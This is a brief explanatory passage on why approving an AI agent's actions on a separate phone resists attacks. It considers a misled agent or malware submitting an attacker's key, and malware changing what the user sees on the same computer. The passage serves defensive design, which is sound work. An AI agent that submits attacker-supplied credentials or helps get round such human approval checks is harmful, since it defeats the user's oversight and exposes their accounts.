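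Approving on a separate phone makes the attack harder. The agent, or malware on the computer, can submit the attacker's key, but the service sends the description of the action directly to the phone. The attacker would have to compromise the phone as well, or persuade the user to approve what it shows. If she approves on the same computer, a misled agent still can't supply her fingerprint, but malware could change what she sees.
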